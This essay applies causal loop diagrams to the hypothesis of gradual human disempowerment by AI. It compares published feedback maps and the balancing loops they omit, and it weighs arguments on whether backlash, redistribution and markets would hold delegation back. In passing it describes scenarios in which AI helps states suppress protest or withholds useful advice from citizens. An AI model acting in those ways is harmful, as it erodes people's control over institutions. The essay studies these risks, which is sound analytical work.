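# Balancing loops left out of feedback maps of AI disempowerment

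## How feedback maps describe AI disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system ever seizing power. Firms, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI a piece at a time until what people want has little effect on what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the hypothesis its name. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a slow build-up of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them. (Delegation here means any transfer of work or decisions from people to AI systems.)

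The disempowerment hypothesis depends on feedback. For example, a firm that replaces staff with AI makes more money and spends some of it on more AI. Researchers often draw such feedback as a causal loop diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. A feedback map of disempowerment is a diagram of this kind, or an argument that a reader could easily turn into one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that two well-known accounts of AI disempowerment, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that increases the danger. He complains that in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Assessing this objection requires some system dynamics, the study of how feedback produces change over time.

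### Arrows, signs and loops

A variable in a causal loop diagram can be anything that goes up or down, such as profits, public anger, or the number of deer in a county. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A plus sign on the arrow means that the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. The signs don't indicate whether an effect is good or bad. For example, the arrow from infected people to new infections gets a plus because more infected people produce more new infections.

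If the arrows lead from a variable back to itself, they form a loop. The Penn State course page *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* gives two examples. Money in a bank account earns interest, which adds to the balance, so the balance grows faster every year. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies any change, including a fall (lower profits lead to lower investment, which leads to lower profits). In the other example, more deer cause more road collisions, which leave fewer deer. This is a balancing loop, which opposes the change that set it off.

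A longer loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing if it has an even number or none. Each minus reverses the direction of the change, so a second minus undoes the first, just as two negative numbers multiply to a positive. For example, warmer air leaves less polar ice (minus), less ice makes the planet less reflective (plus), a less reflective planet absorbs more sunlight (minus), and more absorbed sunlight warms the air (plus). This loop has two minus signs, so it reinforces the warming. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* calls counting the fast way rather than the right way, because one mislabelled arrow flips the answer. It is safer to imagine a small rise in one variable and follow its effects all the way round the loop.

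Here is a reinforcing loop for AI:

delegation → (+) profits → (+) spending on AI → (+) delegation

Profits also pay for lobbying, which gives the loop a second branch:

delegation → (+) profits → (+) lobbying → (−) rules on AI use → (−) delegation

The second branch is also reinforcing because it has two minus signs. Lobbying weakens the rules, and weaker rules allow more delegation. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same loop, in which companies that gain by replacing people use their growing economic power to shape policy and opinion in favour of replacement, and so gain more.

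Against these, set a balancing loop:

delegation → (+) harm → (+) anger → (+) rules on AI use → (−) delegation

When people lose jobs or suffer from an AI system's mistakes, they get angry, legislators respond, and the new rules reduce delegation to AI. This last link is the only negative one, which makes the loop balancing. The rules also appear in the lobbying branch, so legislators are under pressure from both the public and lobbyists.

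### Gain, delay and the limits of a drawing

Whether the reinforcing or the balancing loop prevails depends partly on gain, meaning how strongly a loop responds to a given change. For example, if the reinforcing loop added 30% a year to current delegation and the balancing loop removed 40%, delegation would shrink by 10% a year. If the two percentages were swapped, it would grow by 10% a year, even though every arrow and sign in the diagram would be the same.

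The delay between a change and the response to it matters as much as the strength of a loop. Suppose the balancing loop is again the stronger one but lags by five years, because harm has to happen and become known before a legislature passes rules against it. In those five years delegation grows from 10 units to about 37. Rules sized to the original problem then remove only 4 units, although they would easily have outweighed the growth if they had taken effect at once.

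In system dynamics, *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) defines a dominant loop as one that accounts for at least half of the change in a model's stocks (the quantities that accumulate, such as money in an account) over a chosen period. The method requires a simulation, because it calculates each loop's share of the change at every step by multiplying together the contributions of the loop's links. These shares can change as the simulation runs, so a loop that dominates in the first years may not dominate later.

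Evidence suggests that even an expert may struggle to judge the drawing just by looking at it. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) reports a test in which 172 people at MIT's business school saw a graph of shoppers entering and leaving a store over half an hour. While 94% could read off when the most people entered and when the most left, only 42% could work out when the store was fullest, which is the moment when departures overtake arrivals, even though the problem involved no feedback or delay.

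Modellers have argued since the 1980s about how useful a feedback map is without numbers. In the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, Jack Homer suggests grading modelling work from A to C, as medical researchers grade studies. A map could earn at most a B because nobody can run it and compare the result with history, though he accepts that a simulation built on poor evidence may be no more reliable than a careful map. In 2000, Geoff Coyle had asked whether some situations are so uncertain that putting numbers on them adds nothing. Disempowerment seems like it could be one of them, since most of its links have no agreed measurement. But if those links can't be quantified, nobody can tell whether the reinforcing or the balancing loops will prevail, so a map alone can't show that people will lose their influence.

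Leaving out a loop because its strength is unknown treats that strength as zero. Sterman quotes Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, who made this point about variables omitted for lack of data and called zero "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". In a map made up entirely of reinforcing loops, nothing can stop the growth. Jedlička's complaint therefore deserves an answer, but this doesn't show that he is right about the outcome. Adding an arrow labelled "anger" shows that a response is possible, but the response may still be weak or late.

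### Why institutions might stop needing people

The loops so far explain how delegation could grow, but not why people would lose influence as it does. In principle, a society could hand nearly all its work to machines and still be run for its citizens' benefit. Kulveit and colleagues explain how growing delegation could lead to that loss of influence.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately control these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other, which the paper describes as easier to overlook, is that these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has held roughly steady for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms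 sell people what they want because people have money, and that money comes mainly from work that firms need.

The argument about states is similar. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator depends on police, who can refuse orders. Culture has had a cruder safeguard. Ideas needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

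Human leverage is the influence people have over institutions because those institutions need their work, taxes, votes, spending or consent. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may become a better substitute for human thought in nearly everything. If so, institutions would need people less, so people would have less leverage and institutions would have less reason to serve them, even if nobody intended harm. The loss would also spread between systems, because money influences politics and politics influences money. The researchers doubt that checks and balances between the systems would prevent this.

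The authors concede that the dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their nearest comparison is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income and has little need to tax its citizens. Such governments can be more independent of the public and can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how they are ruled. The comparison also can't show what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks.

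The Saudi case illustrates the distinction Kulveit and colleagues draw between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay prosperous or even grow richer through shares they own or payments from the state, but they have less and less say in economic and political decisions. Elections might continue, with AI systems advising the politicians, drafting the laws and carrying them out. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop supplying costly goods that only humans want.

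A counter-force, meaning any pressure that slows or reverses delegation, could prevent one of these outcomes without affecting the other. The relative kind may also be harder to resist, at least through the balancing loop above, because that loop starts with harm. People whose incomes are rising have less to be angry about, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that growth could hide the shift in power.

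### Three tests for a counter-force

Political backlash, lawsuits, AI failures and electricity shortages might each hold back delegation, but they otherwise have little in common. Three questions help to compare them.

A force can close a balancing loop only if delegation triggers it. A recession with unrelated causes might reduce investment and slow the spread of AI for a few years, but it would have happened anyway, and it would not return in a stronger form if delegation sped up. Outside forces like this may still provide valuable time, but there is no reason to expect them to strengthen as the problem grows.

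A balancing loop can act on something other than delegation. Suppose angry voters win generous payments for displaced workers but no limits on the use of AI. This is a balancing loop, but it reduces hardship while delegation continues. Less hardship may also mean less anger, and so less pressure for rules that would have restrained delegation. Such payments could be excellent policy and could rule out absolute disempowerment for as long as they last, but they would do little about relative disempowerment.

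*Does it keep working as human leverage falls?* A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, the same strike, with the same number of people on the picket line, may achieve nothing. Adding leverage to the diagram gives another loop:

delegation → (−) human leverage → (+) rules on AI use → (−) delegation

Delegation weakens people's ability to obtain the rules that would limit it. This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing, and the gain of the backlash loop falls as delegation rises. Backlash might therefore work well when AI does a tenth of a country's work but fail when AI does nine-tenths, even if the public is just as angry. By contrast, a shortage of electricity would hold firms back whether or not they still needed workers.

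## What the published maps include and leave out

Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition holds for most of the published maps. Of five maps that cover a whole economy or society, only one contains balancing loops, and most of its loops relieve hardship rather than slow delegation to AI.

### Five maps and their missing brakes

The loosest of the five maps is a figure by Kulveit and colleagues showing how the economy, culture and states influence one another. An appendix describes the channels of influence. Some could carry resistance to AI, since governments regulate markets, public opinion sways elections, and stigma can leave an industry unable to hire talented people. But the appendix also lists lobbying and advertising. The figure shows influences in general and has no loop that specifically opposes delegation.

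Users posted two more maps on Futurium, a website that the European Commission hosts. *Seven Feedback Loops* links AI adoption to falling consumer spending, a banking crisis, weakening institutions and four other problems. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, by Jaffar Humayoon, has nine loops, four of them with the same or nearly the same names as loops in *Seven Feedback Loops*. Every loop in both maps makes matters worse.

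CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is an essay rather than a diagram, but its central loop is easy to draw. The firm, which analyses the economy for investors, wrote it as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. The people they laid off buy less, and companies with weaker sales respond by buying still more AI. CitriniResearch calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". By "negative" it means harmful. In system dynamics, negative feedback is another name for a balancing loop, and this loop is a reinforcing one. (The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

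*System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, Moosavihaghighi's paper for the System Dynamics Society's 2025 conference, is the exception. It includes six reinforcing loops and five balancing loops, and uses them to simulate the US economy.

In the table below, "drawn" means the author includes the force in a balancing loop. "Reversed" means the author includes it in a loop where it speeds up delegation or deepens the harm. "Prose" means the author mentions it as a possible brake only outside the loops, even if only to dismiss it. "Absent" means the author doesn't treat it as a possible brake.

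| Counter-force | Kulveit and colleagues | Futurium, seven loops | Futurium, nine loops | CitriniResearch | Moosavihaghighi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public anger or distrust | Prose | Reversed | Reversed | Prose | Drawn |
| Government action after visible harm | Prose | Reversed | Reversed | Prose | Drawn |
| Resistance to AI, or preference for human work | Prose | Prose | Absent | Prose | Drawn |
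| Falling consumer demand | Absent | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Drawn |
| Falling wage rates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reversed | Reversed |
| Physical or technical limits | Absent | Prose | Reversed | Absent | Absent |
| AI failures | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Liability costs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

None of the published maps includes AI failures or liability, although a firm that has to pay for its AI system's mistakes has an obvious reason to use it less. The maps also mostly leave out physical limits. In CitriniResearch's scenario, a leading maker of power-station turbines has sold its entire output until 2040, which suggests that electricity for new data centres would be hard to get. The scenario presents this as good news for the stock market and never as a limit on AI.

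The treatments labelled "Prose" range from recommendation to dismissal. Kulveit and colleagues recommend cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. CitriniResearch mentions the value of human contact mainly to dismiss it. In its scenario, home buyers stop paying for an estate agent's personal service, and commissions for buyers' agents fall from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%.

### The same link with opposite signs

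An absent force is easy to add to a map. The reversed ones are harder to deal with because the authors disagree about what the force does. Consumer demand is the clearest case. In both Futurium maps and in CitriniResearch's essay, the loop runs roughly like this:

delegation → (−) wages paid → (+) consumer spending → (+) company revenue → (−) cost-cutting → (+) delegation

Moosavihaghighi's version is the same as far as revenue and then differs:

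delegation → (−) wages paid → (+) consumer spending → (+) company revenue → (+) AI investment → (+) delegation

Because the first loop has two minus signs and the second has only one, a slump speeds up delegation in the first and slows it down in the second. The disagreement is entirely about what companies do when their sales fall.

CitriniResearch supports its answer with the example of a company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, then cuts its payroll to $70 million and raises its AI budget to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI spending quadruples, so a company short of money has good reason to do this. Moosavihaghighi offers less support for the opposite sign, mainly the observation that companies rethink their investments in a downturn.

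Both could be right about different companies. A business that can replace a salary with a cheap subscription may hurry to do so in a slump, while one building data centres for customers it doesn't have yet may stop. CitriniResearch's example also assumes AI can already do the work more cheaply than staff. Where it can't, a company with falling sales would save money by dropping its AI projects. The sign of this link could therefore vary between industries and change over time, which a single plus or minus can't show.

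The maps also differ on the effects of public anger. In Futurium's seven-loop map, mass unemployment leads to unrest, unrest erodes trust in institutions, and governments that people don't trust respond late or weakly, which makes conditions worse. In one of Moosavihaghighi's loops, dissatisfaction pushes governments to reform, with the New Deal of the 1930s as the example. In another, the loss of trust helps because governments redistribute income to win it back.

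*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a different way for anger to backfire. In its scenario, governments around 2049 rely on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can). These systems amplify whatever holds people's attention, so officials respond to the wrong problem, repeatedly moving money and analysts to the latest outrage. The government loses the staff who could plan ahead, so it delegates more decisions to AI.

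The New Deal shows that anger can lead to major reform, but not how often it does, or whether a government with less money and fewer experienced officials could carry out such reform. The sign of anger's effect plausibly depends on the state's condition at the time. If so, the seven-loop map and Moosavihaghighi's model might describe the same country at different times.

Whether higher energy costs speed up or slow down automation matters for policy. Humayoon argues that AI raises demand for energy, which squeezes companies' profits, and that companies then automate to save money. But higher energy prices also make AI more expensive to use, which others would draw as slowing automation. Both effects can happen at once, because companies under pressure are more eager to cut costs, but automating only helps them if AI is still cheaper than people after the price rise. Humayoon recommends moving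 AI infrastructure off fossil fuels, partly to relieve the cost pressure. If higher energy costs slow automation overall, cheaper power for AI would speed it up.

CitriniResearch and Moosavihaghighi both include ways that lower wages reinforce disempowerment, but leave out one way they counteract it. In CitriniResearch's scenario, laid-off professionals take service jobs and push down pay there, which cuts spending further. For Moosavihaghighi, low wages raise the profits that pay for more AI. Neither considers that cheaper workers are harder for AI to undercut.

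### What the balancing loops restrain

Only two of Moosavihaghighi's five balancing loops act on delegation. They are the demand loop above and cultural resistance, which slows the adoption of AI where unions are strong or the public prefers human workers, as in healthcare and education. The other three reduce inequality or unemployment through retraining, welfare and taxes, but don't limit delegation.

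The simulation's main results are also about hardship. If a cheap Chinese AI model spreads and the US government does nothing, unemployment reaches 6.5% by 2035 and the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality from 0 to 1, reaches 0.52. With AI taxes, retraining and employment quotas, the figures are 4.8% and 0.42. Taxes and quotas might well slow delegation, but the modeller chose to test these policies, so the results aren't evidence that public anger would produce them. Unemployment and inequality also don't measure who makes the decisions, which is what matters for relative disempowerment.

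The paper's numbers need some caution. It reports that US investment in AI grew from $3.8 billion in 2000 to about $104 billion in 2024 and gives the growth rate as 105% a year, but the rate between those two figures is about 15% a year.

Two contributions to the 2026 conference include balancing loops at the scale of a workplace or organisation. Hong, Liu and Wang interviewed 16 technology workers in China, aged 24 to 30. In one of their loops, AI lets people finish tasks faster, managers respond by assigning more, and the overloaded workers come to resent AI and rely on it less. This takes time, which the researchers think is why early accounts of AI at work miss the burnout. In another, workers distrust systems they can't understand and resist using them.

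These loops work only if workers have a choice. One interviewee said the company requires staff to use its algorithms and gives them no authority to change anything. Under a rule like that, workers' resentment might not reduce delegation at all.

*Societal Change in the Age of AI*, which draws on earlier research and consultations with six experts, comes closest to including AI failures. Its starting point is that many organisations invest heavily in AI and get little back. In its model, rising costs, distrust and security risks offset the early gains.

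Both contributions treat these brakes as problems to solve. Hong and colleagues recommend support from managers and openness about how the systems work, because these would strengthen the loops that encourage AI use. *Societal Change in the Age of AI* recommends including more people in the transition so that adoption can last. This may be good advice for an employer, but if it works, it removes the resistance that was slowing delegation.

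None of the conference work is strong evidence about how large these effects are. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* for 2025 and 2026 describe the papers as "networking tools" and advise readers to look for more authoritative versions. The papers do show that modellers can fit balancing loops into a map of AI adoption without much difficulty, so difficulty does not explain why the other authors left them out.

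### Why authors leave the brakes out

Some authors leave them out because they are writing a warning. CitriniResearch is open about this, calling its essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and saying that it wants to prepare readers for unlikely but very bad outcomes. *Seven Feedback Loops* has a similar stated purpose, which is to assess risks rather than predict collapse. It even gives odds:

- 60% for a disruption that retraining, government policy and gradual adaptation keep manageable
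- 25% for a faster disruption that needs emergency measures and may cause a recession lasting two or three years
- 10% for a collapse in which several loops run at once
- 5% for a plateau, because of technical limits or regulation

The most likely outcome therefore depends on forces that are missing from all seven loops. Someone who saw only the diagram would expect an outcome that its author gives a 10% chance.

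Other omissions come from where the author draws the system's boundary. Moosavihaghighi limits the model to unemployment and inequality in the United States up to 2035 and says a wider one would be too complex, which would explain why it has no energy limits. Humayoon leaves out the institutions a country already has, where many of the balancing loops would be. After a reader commented that South Korea and China coordinate their industries in ways that would weaken some of the loops, Humayoon replied in May 2026 that a general analysis "necessarily abstracts away" such institutions, and that the loops do unfold differently where governments have reformed industry, taxes and education together.

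The maps may also leave out some loops because they depend on rare events, though this is an inference and not a reason given in the papers. An arrow in a causal loop diagram suits steady pressures, where a bit more of one thing leads to a bit more of another. It is less suited to a single disaster that changes the law within months. This would fit the table's two empty rows, AI failures and liability, because both depend on accidents. But they may also have been overlooked.

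The most serious reason for leaving out balancing loops is the belief, which several authors argue for explicitly, that they would fail. Kulveit and colleagues doubt checks and balances because influence between the economy, the state and culture can work against people as easily as for them, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway governments and public attitudes. They also warn of shifting the burden, where relief from one source weakens or overloads another source of correction. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. They expect direct limits on AI to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it.

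In Humayoon's version, governments could tax the gains from AI and share them out, but falling wages and spending shrink the tax revenue this would require. Humayoon concludes that governments need to build up a fund early, while the damage is visible but the tax base is still intact. Once the harm becomes obvious, Humayoon expects them to settle for safety frameworks and retraining schemes, which use up political attention without addressing the causes.

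In its essay, CitriniResearch considers the usual sources of recovery, including new jobs and interest-rate cuts. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. CitriniResearch argues that this won't happen again, because AI can also do most of the new jobs. It argues that interest-rate cuts won't help much either, since they make borrowing cheaper but don't make human work more valuable.

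In Sahoo's simulation, an irreversible loss of human capacity occurs after 15–20 years. Giving people ways to contest AI decisions and reserving some official attention for high-impact problems delay the loss to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. No data exist for the world Sahoo describes, so these figures reflect the model's assumptions.

These arguments might be right, but they are a reason to include the balancing loops. If redistribution fails because tax revenue runs out, a map could show the redistribution loop and the link that weakens it. Readers could then ask how quickly revenue would fall and how soon a government would have to act. If the map omits the loop, readers can't tell whether the mapmaker studied redistribution and expects it to fail or never considered it.

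## The case that counter-forces weaken as humans lose leverage

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist disempowerment. Workers may strike, voters may demand limits on AI, and these efforts may succeed for a while. But the researchers argue that people can correct institutions largely because institutions depend on them, so these counter-forces weaken as AI takes over more of the work. If they are right, Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition does little to settle whether people will lose power, because even strong opposition could fail.

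### Why checks and balances might not hold

An obvious objection is that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check. If AI made companies indifferent to the public, voters could elect a government that restrained them. The paper raises this objection and gives three replies.

The paper's first reply is that systems can influence each other whether or not this serves human values. Besides the tobacco companies' campaigns, it cites cultural movements that justified discriminatory laws, and governments that seized property and controlled the news to make the seizures look legitimate. So if companies stopped serving people, the damage would probably spread beyond the economy. The companies would also have reason to influence the government, and AI might find ways to do so that human lobbyists would miss.

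These examples show that checks can fail, but not that they usually do. Tobacco firms delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most cigarette advertising. Defenders of the argument could answer that the public won while society still needed people as workers and taxpayers.

The paper also argues that the same incentives act on all three systems at once, even if no one coordinates them. Companies that build AI profit from weaker rules, governments race one another to develop it, and some people who have intense relationships with chatbots try to reduce the stigma. A healthy government might restrain a harmful industry, but this would be harder while it was under pressure to automate its own offices and army. A country that held back might preserve its citizens' influence but fall behind its rivals, so the most powerful economies could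 be the ones whose citizens have the least influence.

### How redistribution shifts the burden

The remaining reply is that even checks that work can leave people more exposed than before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can happen when one system makes up for another's failure and shifts the burden. Their main example is a government that replaces lost wages with state payments.

Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in tax. AI takes over the job, and the government taxes the employer's AI profits to pay the former worker $40,000 a year. This relieves hardship through a simple balancing loop:

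hardship → (+) state payments → (−) hardship

But if the worker had emigrated before losing the job, the government would have lost $15,000 a year, whereas now it would save $40,000 a year. It has less financial reason to keep the former worker healthy, educated and content, even though the former worker now depends on its payments.

This adds a longer loop:

delegation → (−) wages → (−) state payments → (−) human leverage → (+) rules on AI use → (−) delegation

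The arrow from wages to payments has a minus sign because lower wages lead to higher payments. The loop has four minus signs, an even number, so it is reinforcing. The payments can therefore speed up delegation even while they reduce hardship.

The link from payments to leverage may be the weakest. Retired people in many countries depend on the state for income, yet politicians are often afraid to cut pensions. A payment that ministers can withdraw at will probably creates more dependence than one that the constitution protects or one that comes from shares people own. So how much redistribution shifts the burden might depend on how a government designs it.

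*Position* urges legislators to pass a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, because citizens would still have the leverage to demand the tax. But the paper says governments will lose that incentive because they will depend on taxes on AI instead of taxes on workers. The proposed tax would contribute to that shift, so something else would have to keep governments spending the money on their citizens.

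A government could protect people from manipulative AI content, but it would need more power over what they read and watch. Citizens could guard against abuse of that power by taking more direct control of the government, but then anything that manipulated public opinion would have more influence over the law.

### The shell game

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit (2025) compares conversations he has had about the gradual disempowerment paper to a shell game, in which a swindler hides a pea under one of three shells and moves them so that it is never where the player looks. When he says that automation could cost people their economic power, people often reply that the state will redistribute the gains. When he says that the state may stop responding to people it doesn't need, they reply that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent this. When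 he raises doubts about culture, they go back to economics or government for the solution.

Kulveit accepts that each reply is reasonable on its own. He finds the pattern especially common among specialists, who know one system well and rely on another to solve the problem. He thinks they miss that all the systems are becoming less dependent on people at the same time, and that each problem passed along puts more strain on whichever system is left to keep people in power.

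The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a corporate form for AI agents, and considers the objection that they would build up wealth and speed up disempowerment. For the economic side, it suggests taxing them and redistributing the money, perhaps as a universal basic income. For the rest, it relies on politics: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." That may well be true, but Kulveit's worry is that votes might no longer change what governments do, which could happen even if humans keep the right to vote.

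The chance that all the systems fail depends on whether they fail independently or together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of no longer protecting people. If the three risks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. If they would all fail for the same reason, that chance is 30%.

The shell-game argument has the same limit. An economist can reasonably rely on the state to solve an economic problem, just as a bank can rely on an insurer. This is a mistake only if the economy and the state are likely to fail together, and Kulveit's conversations can't show that they are. He describes the post as a subjective account that his co-authors haven't endorsed.

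Readers of Kulveit's post suggested ways to make the argument more testable. One wanted detailed scenarios, such as what the state might look like in five years and what cheap cognitive work would do to democracy. Another proposed drawing the whole system as a causal graph, so that people could see where the same component recurs or point out missing arrows. Human leverage would be a single variable in such a graph, with arrows to strikes, elections, tax revenue and the loyalty of soldiers, and critics could say which of those arrows they reject.

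### Threats that disable the response

A gang usually takes over a city by frightening witnesses, bribing officers and building a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, rather than by defeating the police in open battle. These tactics make its next crime harder to prosecute. This is a disempowerment spiral, a feedback loop in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. Similar spirals could explain why people might not simply stop AI once things got bad enough.

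To stop a threat, people have to recognise it, agree on a response and have the means to carry it out. AI could interfere with all three. People who get most of their news and analysis from AI systems might not see the problem clearly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government with advanced AI might predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it. Workers would also lose the leverage they get from striking if AI could do their jobs.

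The point of no return could also come long before people lose everything. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. If the real economy behaved like this, the clearest warning would come after AI had taken over much of the work.

Some spirals end because help comes from outside, as when city police who can't beat a gang call in national investigators. If institutions everywhere came to need people less, people would have no outside authority to call.

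David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, described how this might play out in politics in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, recorded in August 2025. His central claim is that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He would not be very scared of a government run by machines if people were still indispensable in some important roles, but he would be much more scared of a government run by people if it needed nobody.

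Duvenaud expects candidates to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. Frustrated voters would choose someone who promised more, with the same result. People living on a basic income would have plenty of free time and a strong reason to campaign for a larger share. He thinks the state could not tolerate today's level of disruption if 30% or 40% of people were free to block roads all day. So it would restrict protest, and it would no longer need to keep people free to go to work.

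The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out a tension in this story, since people seem to be losing power while becoming better able to cause trouble. Duvenaud replied that the trouble itself would provoke the crackdown. So in his version, public anger leads to repression instead of rules on AI. Wiblin also doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force governments into this while their citizens still had money and a strong interest in defending their rights. Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and coordinate to avoid it.

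His evidence from the present is suggestive at best. He believes Canada's government ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because it needed people back at work. That may be part of the explanation, but vaccines and public impatience could also account for it. He also mentions the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital to protest against a vaccine requirement and honked for weeks, and says nobody will have big trucks in the future. The truckers' protest did depend on their jobs, but plenty of protests have been effective without relying on the protesters' work.

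### The premise that carries the argument

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Every important means of correcting institutions depends on people being useful to them.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role.
3. Competition will push institutions to use the substitute.
4. So all the means of correction will weaken together, and none will be able to make up for the loss of the others.

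The most contestable step is the claim that every means of correction depends on humans being useful. If even one strong means of correction doesn't depend on it, people might still be able to restrain AI even if it replaced all human work.

The argument implies that counter-forces will work while institutions still need people, so evidence that they work today can't refute it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe it is currently possible to intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. A better test would be whether institutions that have stopped needing a group of people still serve that group.

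The claim is plainly true of strikes. It is roughly true of boycotts, since most people's spending money comes from wages, though people who live on investments can boycott too. Elections are harder to classify. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, but votes have an effect only if politicians who lose leave office. Officials, judges and soldiers now make sure that they do. If AI systems did those jobs, whether defeated politicians left would depend on whose instructions the systems followed. A country could try to settle that in law while its citizens still had leverage, which would make the effect of their votes depend less on how useful the citizens were.

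Some counter-forces don't depend on humans being useful. A bank that loses money through its AI system's mistakes has a reason to cut back on AI even if it needs no human staff. But the bank would be protecting its profits, so this kind of force may not slow delegation that is profitable but harms people.

A commenter on Kulveit's post raised another objection, asking why institutions haven't abandoned the many people who don't work but are supported by modern economies. A second commenter replied that workers care about relatives who can't work, so the two groups' interests overlap. The second commenter added that societies have sometimes treated people they considered a burden with great cruelty, including genocide and eugenics, often when resources weren't scarce. The first answered that history has examples of both care and cruelty, and that it is hard to know which would apply to AI.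 AI systems lack the biological drive to care for people, but they have learned from more human writing than anyone could read.

The example of pensioners shows that people can receive support without being useful, which counts against any claim that support must fall as usefulness does. But it is weaker evidence about full automation. In every existing case, the people who run the economy have parents and children and expect to grow old themselves. If AI ran the economy, people who didn't work would have no working relatives to speak up for them.

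Good advice from AI systems is a possible counter-force that could grow stronger as AI improves. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that it is the biggest reason for hope, because AI systems that served their users faithfully could warn them of what was coming and help them respond. But he says this might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War, and a government may not let the public use AI that serves them completely. Kulveit makes the related point that companies and governments will build the most capable systems, so those systems may serve their builders first, and could withhold advice on how to organise an effective protest while advising citizens very well on everything else.

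## The case that societies and markets will correct the trend

If people lose influence slowly, they may have time to notice and respond. This is one of Tom Davidson's main replies to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He worries more about AI systems or small groups of people seizing power, because a takeover could be over before anyone understood it, and those behind it would fight back. He argues that gradual disempowerment would happen in the open, and that people would understand it much better once it had started. They would also have better AI to help them deal with it, and a strong reason to stop it if it threatened everyone.

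Davidson wrote the notes in a couple of days and calls them very rough, but Kulveit, Duvenaud and their co-author David Krueger replied in detail.

### Income without work

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic power when they stop earning wages. Davidson replies that people also get income from what they own. If AI systems do all the work and earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers to run more of them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. AI might make most of the news and entertainment, but people would still decide what to pay for.

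Frank Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, makes a related argument about spending. He wrote it for Citadel Securities as a rebuttal of CitriniResearch's spiral of layoffs and falling sales. In national accounts, total spending equals total output, so if AI raises output, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise as well. Owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend or invest it. For a lasting collapse in demand, Flight thinks five things would have to happen together:

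- companies adopt AI much faster
- AI replaces nearly all labour
- governments don't respond with taxes or spending
- profits find hardly anything to invest in
- computing power grows without limit

The accounting is sound, but it doesn't determine who spends. If output rises from 100 to 110 while workers' spending falls from 60 to 30, everyone else's spending has to double, from 40 to 80. Workers' share of spending then drops from 60% to 27%. Something milder happened in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that some commentators see this "Engels' pause" as a better guide to AI than Flight's account. Flight, writing for a trading firm about growth and jobs, doesn't discuss political influence, which people could lose without any crash.

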